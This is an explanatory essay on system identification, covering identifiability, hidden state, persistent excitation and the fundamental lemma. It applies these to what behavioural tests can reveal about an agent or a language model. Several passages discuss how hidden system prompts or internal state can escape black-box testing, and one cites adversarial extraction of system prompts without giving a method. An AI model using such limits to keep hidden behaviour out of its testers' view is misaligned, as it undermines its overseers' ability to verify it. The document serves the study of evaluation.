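# What system identification says about inferring an agent's policy from its observed behaviour

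## System identification and how it applies to an agent

System identification is the branch of control engineering that builds mathematical models of dynamic systems from records of their inputs and outputs. A dynamic system is one whose current behaviour depends on what happened to it earlier, as a furnace's temperature depends on the fuel it burned over the past hour. Engineers use these models to predict what a system will do and to design controllers for it, often because the physics is too complicated to write down in full. The field relies heavily on statistical theory, but Ljung, in *Perspectives on System Identification*, describes it as an art as well as a science because it takes skill to decide how to approach a real problem.

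The engineer Lotfi Zadeh proposed the name "system identification" in 1956 for the problem of finding out by experiment how a black box turns inputs into outputs. According to Gaines's *General System Identification*, Zadeh took three things as given: the box, the set of inputs one may apply to it, and a class of models that the investigator already knows contains a correct one. The task is to observe the box's responses and pick a model from the class that would respond as the box does to every allowed input.

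This statement applies to an agent as well as to a furnace. An agent receives observations and acts, and an investigator may have only black-box access to it, meaning they can supply inputs and record outputs but can't look inside. The investigator wants to infer the agent's policy, which is the map from everything the agent has observed and done so far to the probability of each possible next action.

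### Inputs, outputs and states

The input is what the agent receives, such as an observation or a prompt, and the output is what it produces, such as a movement or a text. Control engineers often use the words the other way round, calling the agent's command an "input" because the machine it controls receives it. When the agent is the system being studied, it makes more sense to name both from the agent's side.

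A system's state is the information inside it that, together with future inputs, determines its future outputs (or their probabilities, if the system is partly random). Two agents in the same state will respond in the same way to the same future inputs, even if their pasts differ.

The best understood systems are the linear time-invariant ones. Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Control-Oriented System Identification*, write them in the standard form

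x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)
y(t) = Cx(t) + Du(t)

where u is the input, y the output, x the state, and A, B, C and D are fixed matrices of coefficients. "Linear" means that, starting from a state of zero, doubling every input doubles every output, and that the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. "Time-invariant" means that the coefficients never change, so the same inputs from the same state have the same effect tomorrow as today.

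### An agent with a habit

Here is about the smallest agent that has any memory:

a(t) = αa(t−1) + βo(t) + e(t)

At each step t the agent receives an observation o(t) and produces an action a(t), both single numbers. The coefficient α measures habit, or how strongly the previous action influences the current one. The coefficient β measures responsiveness to the current observation, and e(t) is random noise. Suppose α = 0.5, β = 2 and a(0) = 0, and the investigator gives the agent the observations 1, 0, 0, 1.

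| t | o(t) | a(t) without noise | e(t) | a(t) with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.1 | 2.1625 |

The first observation produces an action of 2, which halves at every step until the next nonzero observation. The agent is linear, so doubling the observations to 2, 0, 0, 2 would double the actions to 4, 2, 1, 4.5 without noise. Its state is its previous action, so in the matrix notation A and C both equal α, and B and D both equal β. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.15, the agent's policy after an action of 2 and an observation of 0 is to choose a next action between about 0.7 and 1.3 in 95% of cases.

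Engineers call this an ARX model (autoregressive with exogenous input). *Multi-experiment identification from short repeated transients* (2026) uses a larger one to describe how a person holding a Tai Chi posture responds to pushes. That model has more past terms and includes a delay between push and response.

Researchers who study animal choice fit parameters similar to α and β. *Altered cognitive processes shape tactile perception in autism* reports a regression on the choices of six ordinary mice and nine with a mutated *Fmr1* gene, with separate weights for the present stimulus and for the previous stimulus, outcome and choice. The mutant mice had the usual tendency to repeat a choice but used earlier stimuli abnormally, a difference that a single accuracy score could have hidden.

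A model with one past action and one fixed α cannot reproduce two findings from *Temporal regularities shape perceptual decisions and striatal dopamine signals*. Mice changed how much weight they gave their last choice over several days to suit the regularities of their environment. When the stimuli came in random order, the mice were more likely to repeat the choice before last than the last one.

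### What the result depends on

In *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) say that the outcome of an identification experiment depends on the system, the model class, the estimation method and the experimental conditions. The four noisy actions in the table are enough to show the effect of each.

The investigator does not choose the system. With α = 0.5, the effect of an observation halves at every step, so a short record shows nearly all of it. With α = 0.99, the effect takes about 69 steps to halve, so a four-step record shows very little of how it fades.

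The model class is the set of candidate models, which the investigator fixes before analysing the data. Suppose the investigator assumes the agent has no habit and considers only models of the form a(t) = βo(t) + e(t). The best fit is β ≈ 2.13, which predicts an action of 0 at steps 2 and 3, where the agent produced 0.85 and 0.525. A longer record would not help, because no model in the class has memory. Ljung gives an everyday example, an immersion heater with voltage as input and water temperature as output. A linear model from voltage to temperature fails, but a linear model from the square of the voltage can work, because heating power is proportional to that square.

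If the model class is very large, the fitted model can end up as a copy of the data. Finite-state machines, which move between a limited number of internal states according to fixed rules, can reproduce any finite record exactly. Gaines found that when one fits deterministic machines of this kind to purely random sequences, the number of states needed grows until it roughly equals the length of the record. Ljung advises modellers to "not strive for the truth, but for reasonable approximations", and to test every model on data that wasn't used to fit it.

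The estimation method is the procedure that picks one model from the class. One could treat the first two actions as free of noise, which gives β = 2.1 and then α = 0.85/2.1 ≈ 0.40. Least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors over all four steps, gives α ≈ 0.43 and β ≈ 2.02. Both pairs of estimates differ from the true values because of the noise, but the least-squares estimates will approach the true values as the record grows, provided the observations keep varying and the noise is independent from step to step.

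Some recent methods seem to move the choice of model class into pre-training. *In-Context Learning for System Identification* (2026) describes a pre-trained network that takes a stretch of input and output from a new system and directly predicts that system's response to further inputs. The user no longer selects a model structure, but what the network learned in pre-training determines which continuations it treats as plausible.

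The experimental conditions are mainly how the inputs are generated. The investigator may choose the inputs freely, or they may depend partly on the system's earlier outputs, which engineers call a closed loop. Suppose the observation in the example had been 0 at every step. The record would then contain no information about β, and β = 2 and β = 200 would fit equally well however much data were collected. β is therefore not identifiable from that experiment. A property is identifiable when it takes the same value in every model of the class that agrees with unlimited data from the given kind of experiment.

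Poorly chosen experimental conditions are harder to correct than a poor model class or method. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that an investigator can try another model class or method on the same data, but has to run the whole experiment again to change the conditions.

### A game program, a human operator and a language model

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) asks language models to reconstruct 75 hidden game-playing programs from their play. In one game, BattleSnake, the program receives the position on the board and returns a direction of travel. *RevengeBench* calls the position a "state", but it is the program's input. The program's own state is whatever it stores between moves, if anything. The model class is the set of programs that the language model can write. A typical member, which GPT-5 proposed for one snake, discards unsafe moves, heads for the nearest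 food and prefers vertical moves when two are equally good.

The experimental conditions are more restrictive than Zadeh's statement suggests. A learner can watch the hidden program play, and it can write opponents designed to draw out informative moves, but it cannot set up an arbitrary position and see how the program responds. With most agents of interest, a learner can likewise supply only the inputs that the surroundings allow.

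Engineers have treated human operators as systems for much longer. Gaines noted that aircraft designers were already using linear models of the pilot in practice by the late 1970s. These models describe the operator's response as a linear law plus a "remnant", the part that the law doesn't explain. The input is the error the operator sees, and the output is the movement of the control. The state includes whatever the operator carries over from earlier moments, such as a movement already under way. Andersh and Mettler (2018), in *Modeling the Human Visuo-Motor System to Support Remote-Control Operation*, applied system identification to people flying miniature rotorcraft by remote control, and used the pilots' gaze as a measure of what they perceived.

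*Passivity-based Semi-autonomous Rotational Motion Navigation for Rigid-body Networks* (2026) reports a linear model of a person steering the orientation of a group of simulated bodies. In one condition, the model scored 69.40% on the data used for fitting and 66.15% on fresh data, on a scale where 100% is a perfect match and a constant guess at the average scores 0%. The model therefore captures much of the behaviour but leaves a remnant of about a third. Its input also omitted one of the three components of the error on the ground that the operator did not care about it, which is an assumption about the person's aims made before any fitting began.

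A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines the model as a system whose state is the entire sequence of tokens so far. At each step, either the user adds a token, which is the input, or the user adds nothing and the model draws the next token at random from its own probabilities and appends it. The output is the most recent stretch of the sequence. The model's own tokens become part of the state, so they affect its later output, much as a(t−1) affects the next action of the agent with a habit. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model is deterministic because it always takes the most probable token.

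The definition allows the user to insert a token at any moment, but Bhargava and colleagues note that commercial interfaces may not permit this. If the developer hides part of the text from the tester, such as standing instructions placed before the conversation, part of the state is also hidden.

The state of a real model is bounded, because the model reads only a window of fixed length. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite-state machine, with one state for each possible content of the window. Theorists have studied such machines since the 1950s, but this one is extremely large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, there are about 10 to the power 4,699 possible contents. A tester can observe only a tiny fraction of them, so any conclusion about the rest has to rely on a much narrower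 model class.

### Three levels of knowledge

In system identification, Ljung describes models by colour. A white-box model comes from physical first principles, a black-box model is a flexible function fitted to data, and there are many shades of grey between them. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong applied these terms to the agent instead of the model, to separate several things that people can mean by "knowing" an agent.

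In this scheme, black-box knowledge of an agent is knowledge of its policy, which is enough to predict its output in any circumstances. White-box knowledge is knowledge of the algorithm that produces the policy, including its parts and how they connect. Armstrong's "structured white-box knowledge" adds labels for the parts, such as "belief", "preference" or "action selector".

For the agent with a habit, black-box knowledge consists of α, β and the distribution of the noise. A white-box description would also specify whether the agent stores its last action and halves it when the next observation arrives, or halves it first and stores the result. No input could reveal this difference. Whether to label the habit a preference or a belief is a further question. One observer might explain it as a dislike of sudden changes, which is a preference, and another as a conviction that single observations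 are unreliable, which is a belief.

Armstrong drew a parallel distinction between levels of access. Complete access at one level gives, in principle, complete knowledge at that level, so someone who could run the agent in every possible situation would know its whole policy. Real testers have partial black-box access, which is a record of what the agent did in some situations. They may hope to infer the full policy from that record, and the algorithm or its labels from the policy, but one inference may succeed while the other fails. How much can testers infer from behavioural data, with which experiments, and under which assumptions about the agent?

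## What perfect input-output data leaves undetermined

A tester who could run an agent on every possible sequence of inputs and record every output without error would know its policy, at least for the starting state used in those runs. They would still not know everything about the agent, and more runs of the same kind would add no information.

In *On Structural Identifiability*, Bellman and Åström (1970) introduced the standard term for this problem. A parameter is structurally identifiable when no model in the class with a different value of that parameter would produce the same outputs for every input. The definition assumes noise-free records of unlimited length. Bellman and Åström asked how much a system's inputs and outputs reveal about its internal structure, and which experiments would determine its internal couplings uniquely. They paid particular attention to compartmental models,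 which describe how a substance moves between parts of a system, such as a drug between blood and tissue.

Even a very simple agent can have parameters that perfect input-output data leaves undetermined. Suppose an agent perceives each observation o(t) with sensitivity s and acts on what it perceives with vigour v, so that its action is a(t) = v·s·o(t). Every action is twice the observation if s = 0.5 and v = 4, and also if s = 2 and v = 1. The product v·s is structurally identifiable, but v and s individually are not. To separate them, a tester would have to measure the perceived signal inside the agent or assume a value for one of them.

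### Different matrices, same responses

The same thing happens on a larger scale in linear systems of the standard form x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), y(t) = Cx(t) + Du(t). Start such a system in state zero and give it an input of 1 followed by zeros. The outputs are D, CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, which engineers call the impulse response. For the agent with a habit, with α = 0.5 and β = 2, the impulse response is 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Because the system is linear and time-invariant, its response to any other input is a sum of delayed and rescaled copies of this one. The transfer function puts the whole sequence into one formula:

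G(z) = D + CB/z + CAB/z² + … = C(zI − A)⁻¹B + D

Here I is the identity matrix, and each division by z represents a one-step delay. Perfect data from a system that starts at zero therefore determine the transfer function.

They don't fix A, B and C. Take any invertible matrix T and describe the state by new coordinates q, where x = Tq. The matrices become T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B and CT, and D stays the same. Lall, in *Kalman canonical form*, derives the transfer function of the new description in essentially two lines:

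CT(zI − T⁻¹AT)⁻¹T⁻¹B + D = CT(T⁻¹(zI − A)T)⁻¹T⁻¹B + D
= C(zI − A)⁻¹B + D

The second line follows because T and T⁻¹ cancel on both sides of the inverse. For the agent with a habit, T is a single number. Setting T = 2 turns the version that stores its last action into the version that stores half of it, so the two versions produce the same output for every input.

With two state variables, a change of coordinates can alter the apparent wiring of the agent. Suppose an agent keeps two separate memory traces of its observations, one fading faster than the other, and acts on their sum:

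x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + o(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.2x₂(t) + o(t)
a(t) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)

Now describe the same agent by the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂:

s(t+1) = 0.35s(t) + 0.15d(t) + 2o(t)
d(t+1) = 0.15s(t) + 0.35d(t)
a(t) = s(t)

After a single observation of 1, both descriptions give the actions 2, 0.7, 0.29, 0.133 and so on. In one, the two variables never interact and both receive the observation. In the other, each variable feeds the other, and only s receives the observation or affects the action. An engineer could build either machine, so the internal couplings that Bellman and Åström asked about are not identifiable here. The two rates of fading, 0.5 and 0.2, are identifiable because they are the eigenvalues of A, which no change of coordinates alters.

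Kalman (1963) proved in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that if the coefficients are constant, any two models that produce the same impulse response with the fewest possible state variables differ only by a fixed matrix T. Kalman also found that when the coefficients change over time, a stable model and an unstable one can produce the same impulse response, so a tester may not even be able to tell whether the system is stable.

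Whether a change of coordinates matters depends on the model class. *On Structural Identification* (Travis and Haddock, 1981) gives a test for models in which the input can move every part of the state and the output shows every part. The parameters of such a model are identifiable if and only if no change of coordinates turns it into another model in the class. If A, B and C may take any values, such a change always exists. If the tester knows that the agent has two separate traces and acts on their plain sum, the description in terms of s and d is no longer in the class. The data then determine both rates of fading and both responses to the observation, but not which trace is called the first.

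### Parts of the state that experiments miss

So far, the input has been able to move every part of the state, and every part has affected the output. Kalman showed that a linear system can also have parts for which one or both of these fail. A part of the state is controllable if some sequence of inputs drives it away from zero, and observable if a difference in its value eventually changes the output. With suitable coordinates, the state variables of any linear system divide into four groups, one for each combination of these two properties, though some groups may be empty.

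| Can the input move it? | Does the output show it? | What perfect data reveal about it |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | everything, up to a change of coordinates |
| yes | no | nothing |
| no | yes | nothing if it starts at zero, otherwise how it develops from its starting value |
| no | no | nothing |

The Kalman decomposition sorts a linear model's state variables into four groups, according to whether the input can move them and whether the output shows them. Variables that the output doesn't show may depend on the rest of the system, but they don't affect the variables that it does show. Variables that the input can't move may affect the others, but they don't depend on those that it can move. As a result, only the group that the input moves and the output shows affects the transfer function. A model has the fewest possible state variables exactly when the other three groups are empty.

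Two additions to the agent with a habit show what this means in practice. The first is a tally m, which the agent doubles at every step before adding the new observation, so m(t) = 2m(t−1) + o(t). The agent never uses m to choose an action. The second is a bias w, which starts at some value, shrinks by a fifth at every step whatever the agent observes, and adds directly to the action:

a(t) = 0.5a(t−1) + 2o(t) + w(t)
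w(t) = 0.8w(t−1)

| t | o(t) | Tally m(t) | a(t) if w(0) = 0 | w(t) if w(0) = 1 | a(t) if w(0) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.512 | 1.532 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.4096 | 3.1756 |

The agent's observations change the tally, but the tally never affects its actions. The agent could triple the tally at each step, or not keep one, and still act the same way. Lall gives a similar example, in which the input excites an unstable variable that grows without limit but has no effect on the output. In a real machine, the memory would eventually overflow and the linear model would stop being correct.

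If a tally changed the agent's actions once it passed 1,000, some sequence of inputs would expose it. Perfect data would therefore reveal the tally, but an ordinary set of tests could easily miss it.

The bias, by contrast, affects the output but is not affected by observations. If it starts at zero, it stays there, and the output would be the same if the factor were 0.3 or 1.5 instead of 0.8. If it starts at 1, a tester who knows α and β can subtract the effects of habit and observation from each action, which leaves 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, and read off the factor. A tester who has only seen the agent start at zero therefore could not predict how another copy, started at 1, would behave.

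### Systems that no input can separate

*Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) shows exactly how much remains undetermined in cases like the bias that starts at zero. It assumes that the tester measures the entire state without error and needs to find only A and B. A black-box tester has much less information, so it can't do better than this result allows.

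They define the visible subspace as the part of the state space that an experiment can reach from a given starting state x(0). It is spanned by x(0), the columns of B, which are the directions in which the input pushes the system, and the products of these vectors with powers of A up to n − 1, where n is the number of state variables.

The main theorem describes every system that no input can distinguish from the true one, for a given starting state. These systems have the same B as the true system, and their A acts the same way on the visible subspace but can act in any way outside it. If the state has n dimensions and the visible subspace has k, then n(n − k) parameters of A remain undetermined, and the whole system is identifiable only when k = n.

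The agent with a bias has two state variables, its last action and w. If w starts at zero, then n = 2 and k = 1, so two numbers remain free: the rate at which w changes and the strength of its effect on the action. If w starts at 1, then k = 2 and nothing remains free. A nonzero starting state can thus help identify the system, as an input can. Ulusarslan and colleagues simulated systems with many zero coefficients and varied how many entries of the starting state were nonzero. When about a quarter were nonzero, the whole system was identifiable in 27% of cases. The figure rose to 52% with half nonzero, 76% with three quarters and 100% with all.

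A single experiment with a sufficiently varied input rules out as many candidate models as trying every possible input from the same starting state. A second experiment from a different starting state can rule out more, because the remaining candidates must fit both experiments. For an agent, this would mean resetting it to a different internal state, which testers with only black-box access often cannot do.

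Fitting software usually returns one of the candidate systems without indicating that others fit equally well. Ulusarslan and colleagues tried four methods on 270 simulated systems with ten state variables and between five and ten visible dimensions. With five visible dimensions, 50 of the 100 entries of A are free. Without noise, three of the methods recovered the visible part almost exactly but got the full system wrong, so a good fit to the record is no evidence about the invisible part. Their errors shrank as the number of visible dimensions rose. The fourth method, a model trained by gradient descent, didn't fully recover even the visible part, probably because training didn't fit the data perfectly.

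### Histories with the same futures

Finite-state machines have the same kind of ambiguity, although they have no matrices. Suppose an agent reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports after each symbol whether it has seen an even or an odd number of 1s. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a two-state machine of this kind, in which a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. A four-state machine that counts the 1s modulo 4, and reports only whether the count is even or odd, would give the same answers. The strings 001 and 111 would leave it in different states, but no sequence of further symbols would make its reports differ.

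One can define a state from behaviour alone as a class of equivalent histories. Two histories are equivalent if every possible continuation would produce the same outputs after both, or the same output probabilities if the agent acts at random. In the example, 001 and 111 belong to one class and 011 belongs to the other.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem makes this precise for machines that accept or reject strings. As *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) explains, a finite machine can accept exactly the right strings if and only if there are finitely many classes, and the smallest such machine has one state for each class. For any two of its states, some continuation leads to acceptance from one and rejection from the other. The smallest machine is unique except for the names of its states, which is a much weaker ambiguity than a linear system's choice of coordinates.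 But even with perfect data, a tester cannot tell whether the actual machine is the smallest one or a larger one that behaves identically, like the cycle of four.

The theorem also suggests a way to test models. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* checks whether a generative model treats two sequences alike when they lead to the same true state and differently when they don't. A model could fail this test even if most of its next-step predictions were valid, because the test compares whole continuations.

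Real testers can't try every continuation. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for observers with limited memory and a limited number of steps. Any fixed set of such observers defines its own smallest set of states, obtained by merging all histories that no observer in the set can tell apart. The paper is about an agent exploring an environment, but the mathematics applies equally to a tester probing an agent.

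Suppose the agent must read five 0s in a row before it reports whether the number of 1s so far is even. A tester who can add at most four symbols to the histories 01 and 11 never gets a report, so the tester counts them as one state, even though adding five 0s to each would reveal two.

Nixon proved that merging the histories preserves the exact expected value of every objective that depends only on what the observer can see and do, at least when the observer's rule may vary from step to step. There is no such guarantee for objectives that depend on the hidden state. In the Tiger problem, a standard test case, an agent must choose between two doors and loses 100 points if it opens the one that hides a tiger. Nixon's bound on the loss from merging is not useful there, because the penalty depends on which door the tiger is behind, and the observations do not determine that.

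### Language models with visible and hidden text

The same question arises in practice with language models, because some of the text they work from may be hidden from the user. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) treats the context window, the last c tokens, as the model's entire state, so each new token pushes out the oldest.

They proved that an outside observer can always reconstruct the last t tokens of the state after t steps, and the whole state once t reaches the window length c. The proof tracks the tokens as they move through the window. Suppose the window holds four tokens, initially an unknown prompt p₁p₂p₃p₄. After the model produces u₁, u₂ and u₃, the window contains p₄u₁u₂u₃, and one step later it contains only text the observer has seen. If the prompt is visible too, the observer knows the state from the beginning.

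The theorem assumes a deterministic rule for choosing each token, but it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. It also doesn't identify the policy, because an observer who knows every token in the window still has to find out how the network maps that window to the next token.

The proof fails if a provider adds a system prompt (hidden standing instructions). In the version of the model that Liu and colleagues tested, the hidden prompt occupies an extra position that new text never pushes out. For each visible user prompt, they tried many hidden prompts, generated up to 100 tokens by always choosing the most probable one, and looked for hidden prompts that produced exactly the same text. They used GPT-2 (2019) and LLaMA-2-7B (2023), which are now far out of date.

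| What was hidden | Largest share giving the same text, GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A single token | 35% | 20% |
| A vector that is not a word (the average of ten random tokens) | 70% | 15% |
| The size of a memory of the model's last prediction | 80% | 30% |

Liu and colleagues also proved that a model which feeds continuous vectors rather than tokens back into itself can be unobservable in principle. Their evidence on fixed hidden prompts comes from experiments with very short prompts and ordinary sentences as user input. When they instead optimized the user prompt to bring out differences between 1,000 possible hidden tokens in GPT-2, the largest group that still gave the same text shrank to about 1%. That group still contained more than one token, so the model was not fully observable.

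Later work suggests that real system prompts are often much easier to detect. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 288,000 responses from four families of models on eight benchmarks. The choice of system prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in responses on average. It explained 43% on GSM8K, which consists of math word problems, but only 1.7% on MMLU, which consists of general knowledge questions, because most prompts lead to the same answer there.

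They then tested whether they could recognize a paraphrased copy of a known prompt from the responses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.876 when the copy ran on the same model as the original. As in the GPT-2 experiment, the result depended on the inputs. Selecting the MMLU questions most sensitive to the prompt raised the score on new questions from 0.878 to 0.980. Adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone reduced the score from 0.978 to 0.547 on one task with short answers. The method can only confirm a suspicion about a particular prompt. It does not recover an unknown one, though adversarial questions sometimes can. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which such questions extracted system prompts word for word from commercial systems more than 80% of the time.

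Hidden changes to the input are common. *AgentProv* (2026) reports a scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers. Of these, 44% departed from the model's official conversation format, and some of them inserted hidden system prompts. Even a trivial insertion can mislead a test that assumes there is none. When the experimenters added a system message containing only a space, a statistical comparison of output text wrongly indicated a different model in three of five cases.

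A tester can often identify the underlying model anyway. *Forty Questions* (2026) matches models against 94 stored profiles, using only one-word answers. With 31 questions asked four times each, it identified 14 models correctly every time when they had no system prompt, and 91% to 94% of the time when they ran under a short system prompt that the profiles did not include. A tester can therefore know which model they are testing without knowing its instructions.

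The missing information is usually present inside the network. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different internal activations, and shows how to recover the prompt from them. Working through the prompt one position at a time from the start, the procedure tries each token in the vocabulary and keeps the one whose activation matches. A black-box tester can't do this without access to the activations. Much of the information that distinguishes prompts is lost when the network reduces its activations to one chosen token.

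Some apparent hidden states do not exist. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models said they had thought of a number, and the experimenters asked whether it was 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a model had settled on one number, its probabilities of answering yes would add up to one. They did not, and most models were inclined to say yes to 7. This fits the theorem of Liu and colleagues, because a model whose only state is the visible text has nowhere to keep a number it hasn't written down. A model could keep the number by first writing it in a scratchpad hidden from the user.

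The theorem also depends on old text leaving the window. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) applies Kalman's two properties to Mamba, a language model that carries a vector of numbers from one token to the next. Traces of early text can remain in this vector indefinitely, so an observer who missed the beginning may not be able to reconstruct the state by waiting.

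### What assumptions about structure add

These results support a general argument that behaviour implies internal structure only if one already assumes something about that structure. Suppose a box has a button and a wire that carries current while someone holds the button down. The button may close a switch, or it may send a radio signal to a distant computer, which signals back to close the circuit. Both designs, and any number of others, give the same record of presses and currents. Applied to AI, the argument is that behavioural tests cannot detect internal structure that does not show in behaviour.

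One reply is that testers usually know more than the argument assumes. For example, they can time the response, and a detour by radio takes longer than a switch. But timing is another output, so measuring it adds data without removing the problem. Knowing a limit on the agent's size helps more. If a linear agent's responses require two state variables, and the tester knows it has only two, the agent has no room for a hidden tally, and only the choice of coordinates is undetermined. A preference for simple explanations leads to the same model, but with less justification. The smallest model is essentially unique by Kalman's theorem, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the actual system is the smallest.

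A size limit helps more the closer it is to the size the behaviour requires, which is hard to estimate. For a large neural network, the limit is likely to be so far above that size that it excludes very little. Knowledge of the architecture can be more useful. Liu and colleagues' theorem rules out a secret memory between messages because it assumes that the visible window is the model's entire state. A tester with only black-box access has to rely on the developer for that assumption.

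## How varied the test inputs must be

Two noise-free agents with a habit both follow a(t) = αa(t−1) + βo(t), one with α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the other with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. If a tester shows them the observation 1 at every step, both settle at an action of 1, because the settled action is β/(1 − α). From then on, each step yields only the equation 1 = α + β, so any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit the rest of the record, however long it is.

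In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) used the proof checker Lean to prove that any two ARX models with different coefficients make different predictions for at least one signal, because a single pulse isolates each coefficient in turn. The model class is therefore not the reason identification fails.

Suppose the tester now waits until both agents have settled and then shows them a 0. The next action equals α, which is 0.5 for one agent and 0.8 for the other, and the tester can then calculate β as 1 − α. Alternating the observations between 1 and −1 works less well. The actions settle into an alternation of size β/(1 + α), which is 0.33 for the first agent and 0.11 for the second. This distinguishes the two, but an agent with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6 would also settle at 0.33. The tester therefore needs a way to tell, before running the test, whether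 an input is varied enough.

### Persistent excitation

Write the input record in a row, write the same record shifted by one step below it, and continue for L rows. Engineers call this table the input's Hankel matrix. The input is persistently exciting of order L if the L rows are linearly independent, so that no row is a weighted sum of the others (the matrix has "full row rank"). Here are three rows for four inputs of five steps each:

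| Input | First row | Shifted one step | Shifted two steps | Independent rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Alternating: 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, 1 | −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1 | 1 |
| Sinusoid: 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 0, −1, 0 | 2 |
| Coin tosses: 1, 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1 | −1, 1, 1 | 3 |

The constant and the alternating input have order 1 no matter how long they run. A sinusoid of frequency ω has order 2, because each value equals 2cos(ω) times the previous value minus the one before that. Each additional sinusoid with a new frequency adds 2 to the order. Random numbers from a continuous range have no such pattern, so only the length of the record limits their order. *A note on input signal generators* (2026) points out that T samples cannot have an order above (T + 1)/2, because the matrix would then have more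 rows than columns.

Markovsky, Prieto-Araujo and Dörfler, in *On the persistency of excitation*, give a more intuitive interpretation of an input's order. In a long enough record, it is the number of state variables that a linear system with no input of its own needs to generate that input. A constant needs one state variable, and a sinusoid needs two.

An exciting input doesn't have to look random. Nine observations with a 1 in the middle and 0s everywhere else have order 5, the highest possible for nine samples, because each shift moves the 1 to a different column.

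### The fundamental lemma

*A note on persistency of excitation* (Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues, 2005) gives a condition under which a single record contains everything about a linear system's behaviour. The result, now known as the fundamental lemma, applies to a linear time-invariant system with n state variables, all of which the input can move. A window of length L is the inputs and outputs over L consecutive steps. If the recorded input is persistently exciting of order n + L, every window of length L that the system could produce is a weighted sum of windows of that length in the record.

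For one input, two state variables and windows of length 3, the lemma asks for order 5, and order 5 takes at least nine samples. The agent with two memory traces from the previous section has two state variables. If it starts with both traces at zero and the tester uses the single pulse, the record is:

| t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o(t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
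| a(t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.133 |

The record contains seven windows of length 3, each made up of three observations and three actions. Suppose the tester wants to know how the agent would respond to the observations 3, −1, 0 when starting from zero. The window that begins at step 5 has observations 1, 0, 0 and actions 0, 2, 0.7. The window that begins at step 4 has observations 0, 1, 0 and actions 0, 0, 2. Multiplying the first window by 3 and subtracting the second gives the observations 3, −1, 0 and the actions 0, 6, 0.1. These are exactly the actions the agent would take, and the tester found them without working out the coefficients of the agent's policy.

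The coefficients are in the record too. The windows of this agent fill only five of the six available dimensions (three for the free choice of observations and two for the state), which leaves one equation that they all satisfy:

a(t+2) = 0.7a(t+1) − 0.1a(t) + 2o(t+1) − 0.7o(t)

This is the agent's complete law, and it predicts responses of any length.

To use the lemma, the tester must already know that the agent is linear, that its coefficients do not change, that the record is free of noise, and that the input can move every part of the state. If the input cannot move some part, such as the bias in the previous section, that part could stay at zero throughout the test and still affect the actions on another occasion. Markovsky and colleagues note that the tester cannot confirm this last condition from the data.

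Finally, the tester needs an upper limit on n. The only drawback of a generous limit is a longer test. With m inputs, the record must contain at least (n + L)(m + 1) − 1 samples. For one input, two state variables and windows of length 3, the minimum is 9 samples. Allowing for 100 state variables and windows of length 101 raises it to 401. Using 50 inputs in the first example raises it to 254.

Willems and colleagues found it "somewhat surprising" that windows of length L require excitation of order n + L rather than L. Markovsky and colleagues later explained the extra n for agents with one input. Order L is enough from almost every starting state, but it fails from special ones in which the agent's own dynamics leave no trace in the output, which then contains only patterns already present in the input. Markovsky and colleagues simulated a random system with four state variables, using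 windows of length 5. Inputs of order 5, 8 and 9 all gave complete data from a random starting state, but only order 9 did from the special one.

The agents at the start of this section were in such a state, because under a constant observation of 1 the special starting state is the action the agent settles at. If the first agent had started from an action of 0, its actions would have been 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and the first two would have determined both coefficients. But black-box testers often can't choose the starting state.

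### Why a less varied input is not enough

The fundamental lemma shows that a sufficiently exciting input is enough. In *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025) proved that this much variation is also necessary if the tester wants a guarantee that covers every candidate. They call an input universal if it gives complete data on windows of length L from every controllable system with n state variables, whatever the starting state. An input is universal if and only if it is persistently exciting of order n + L.

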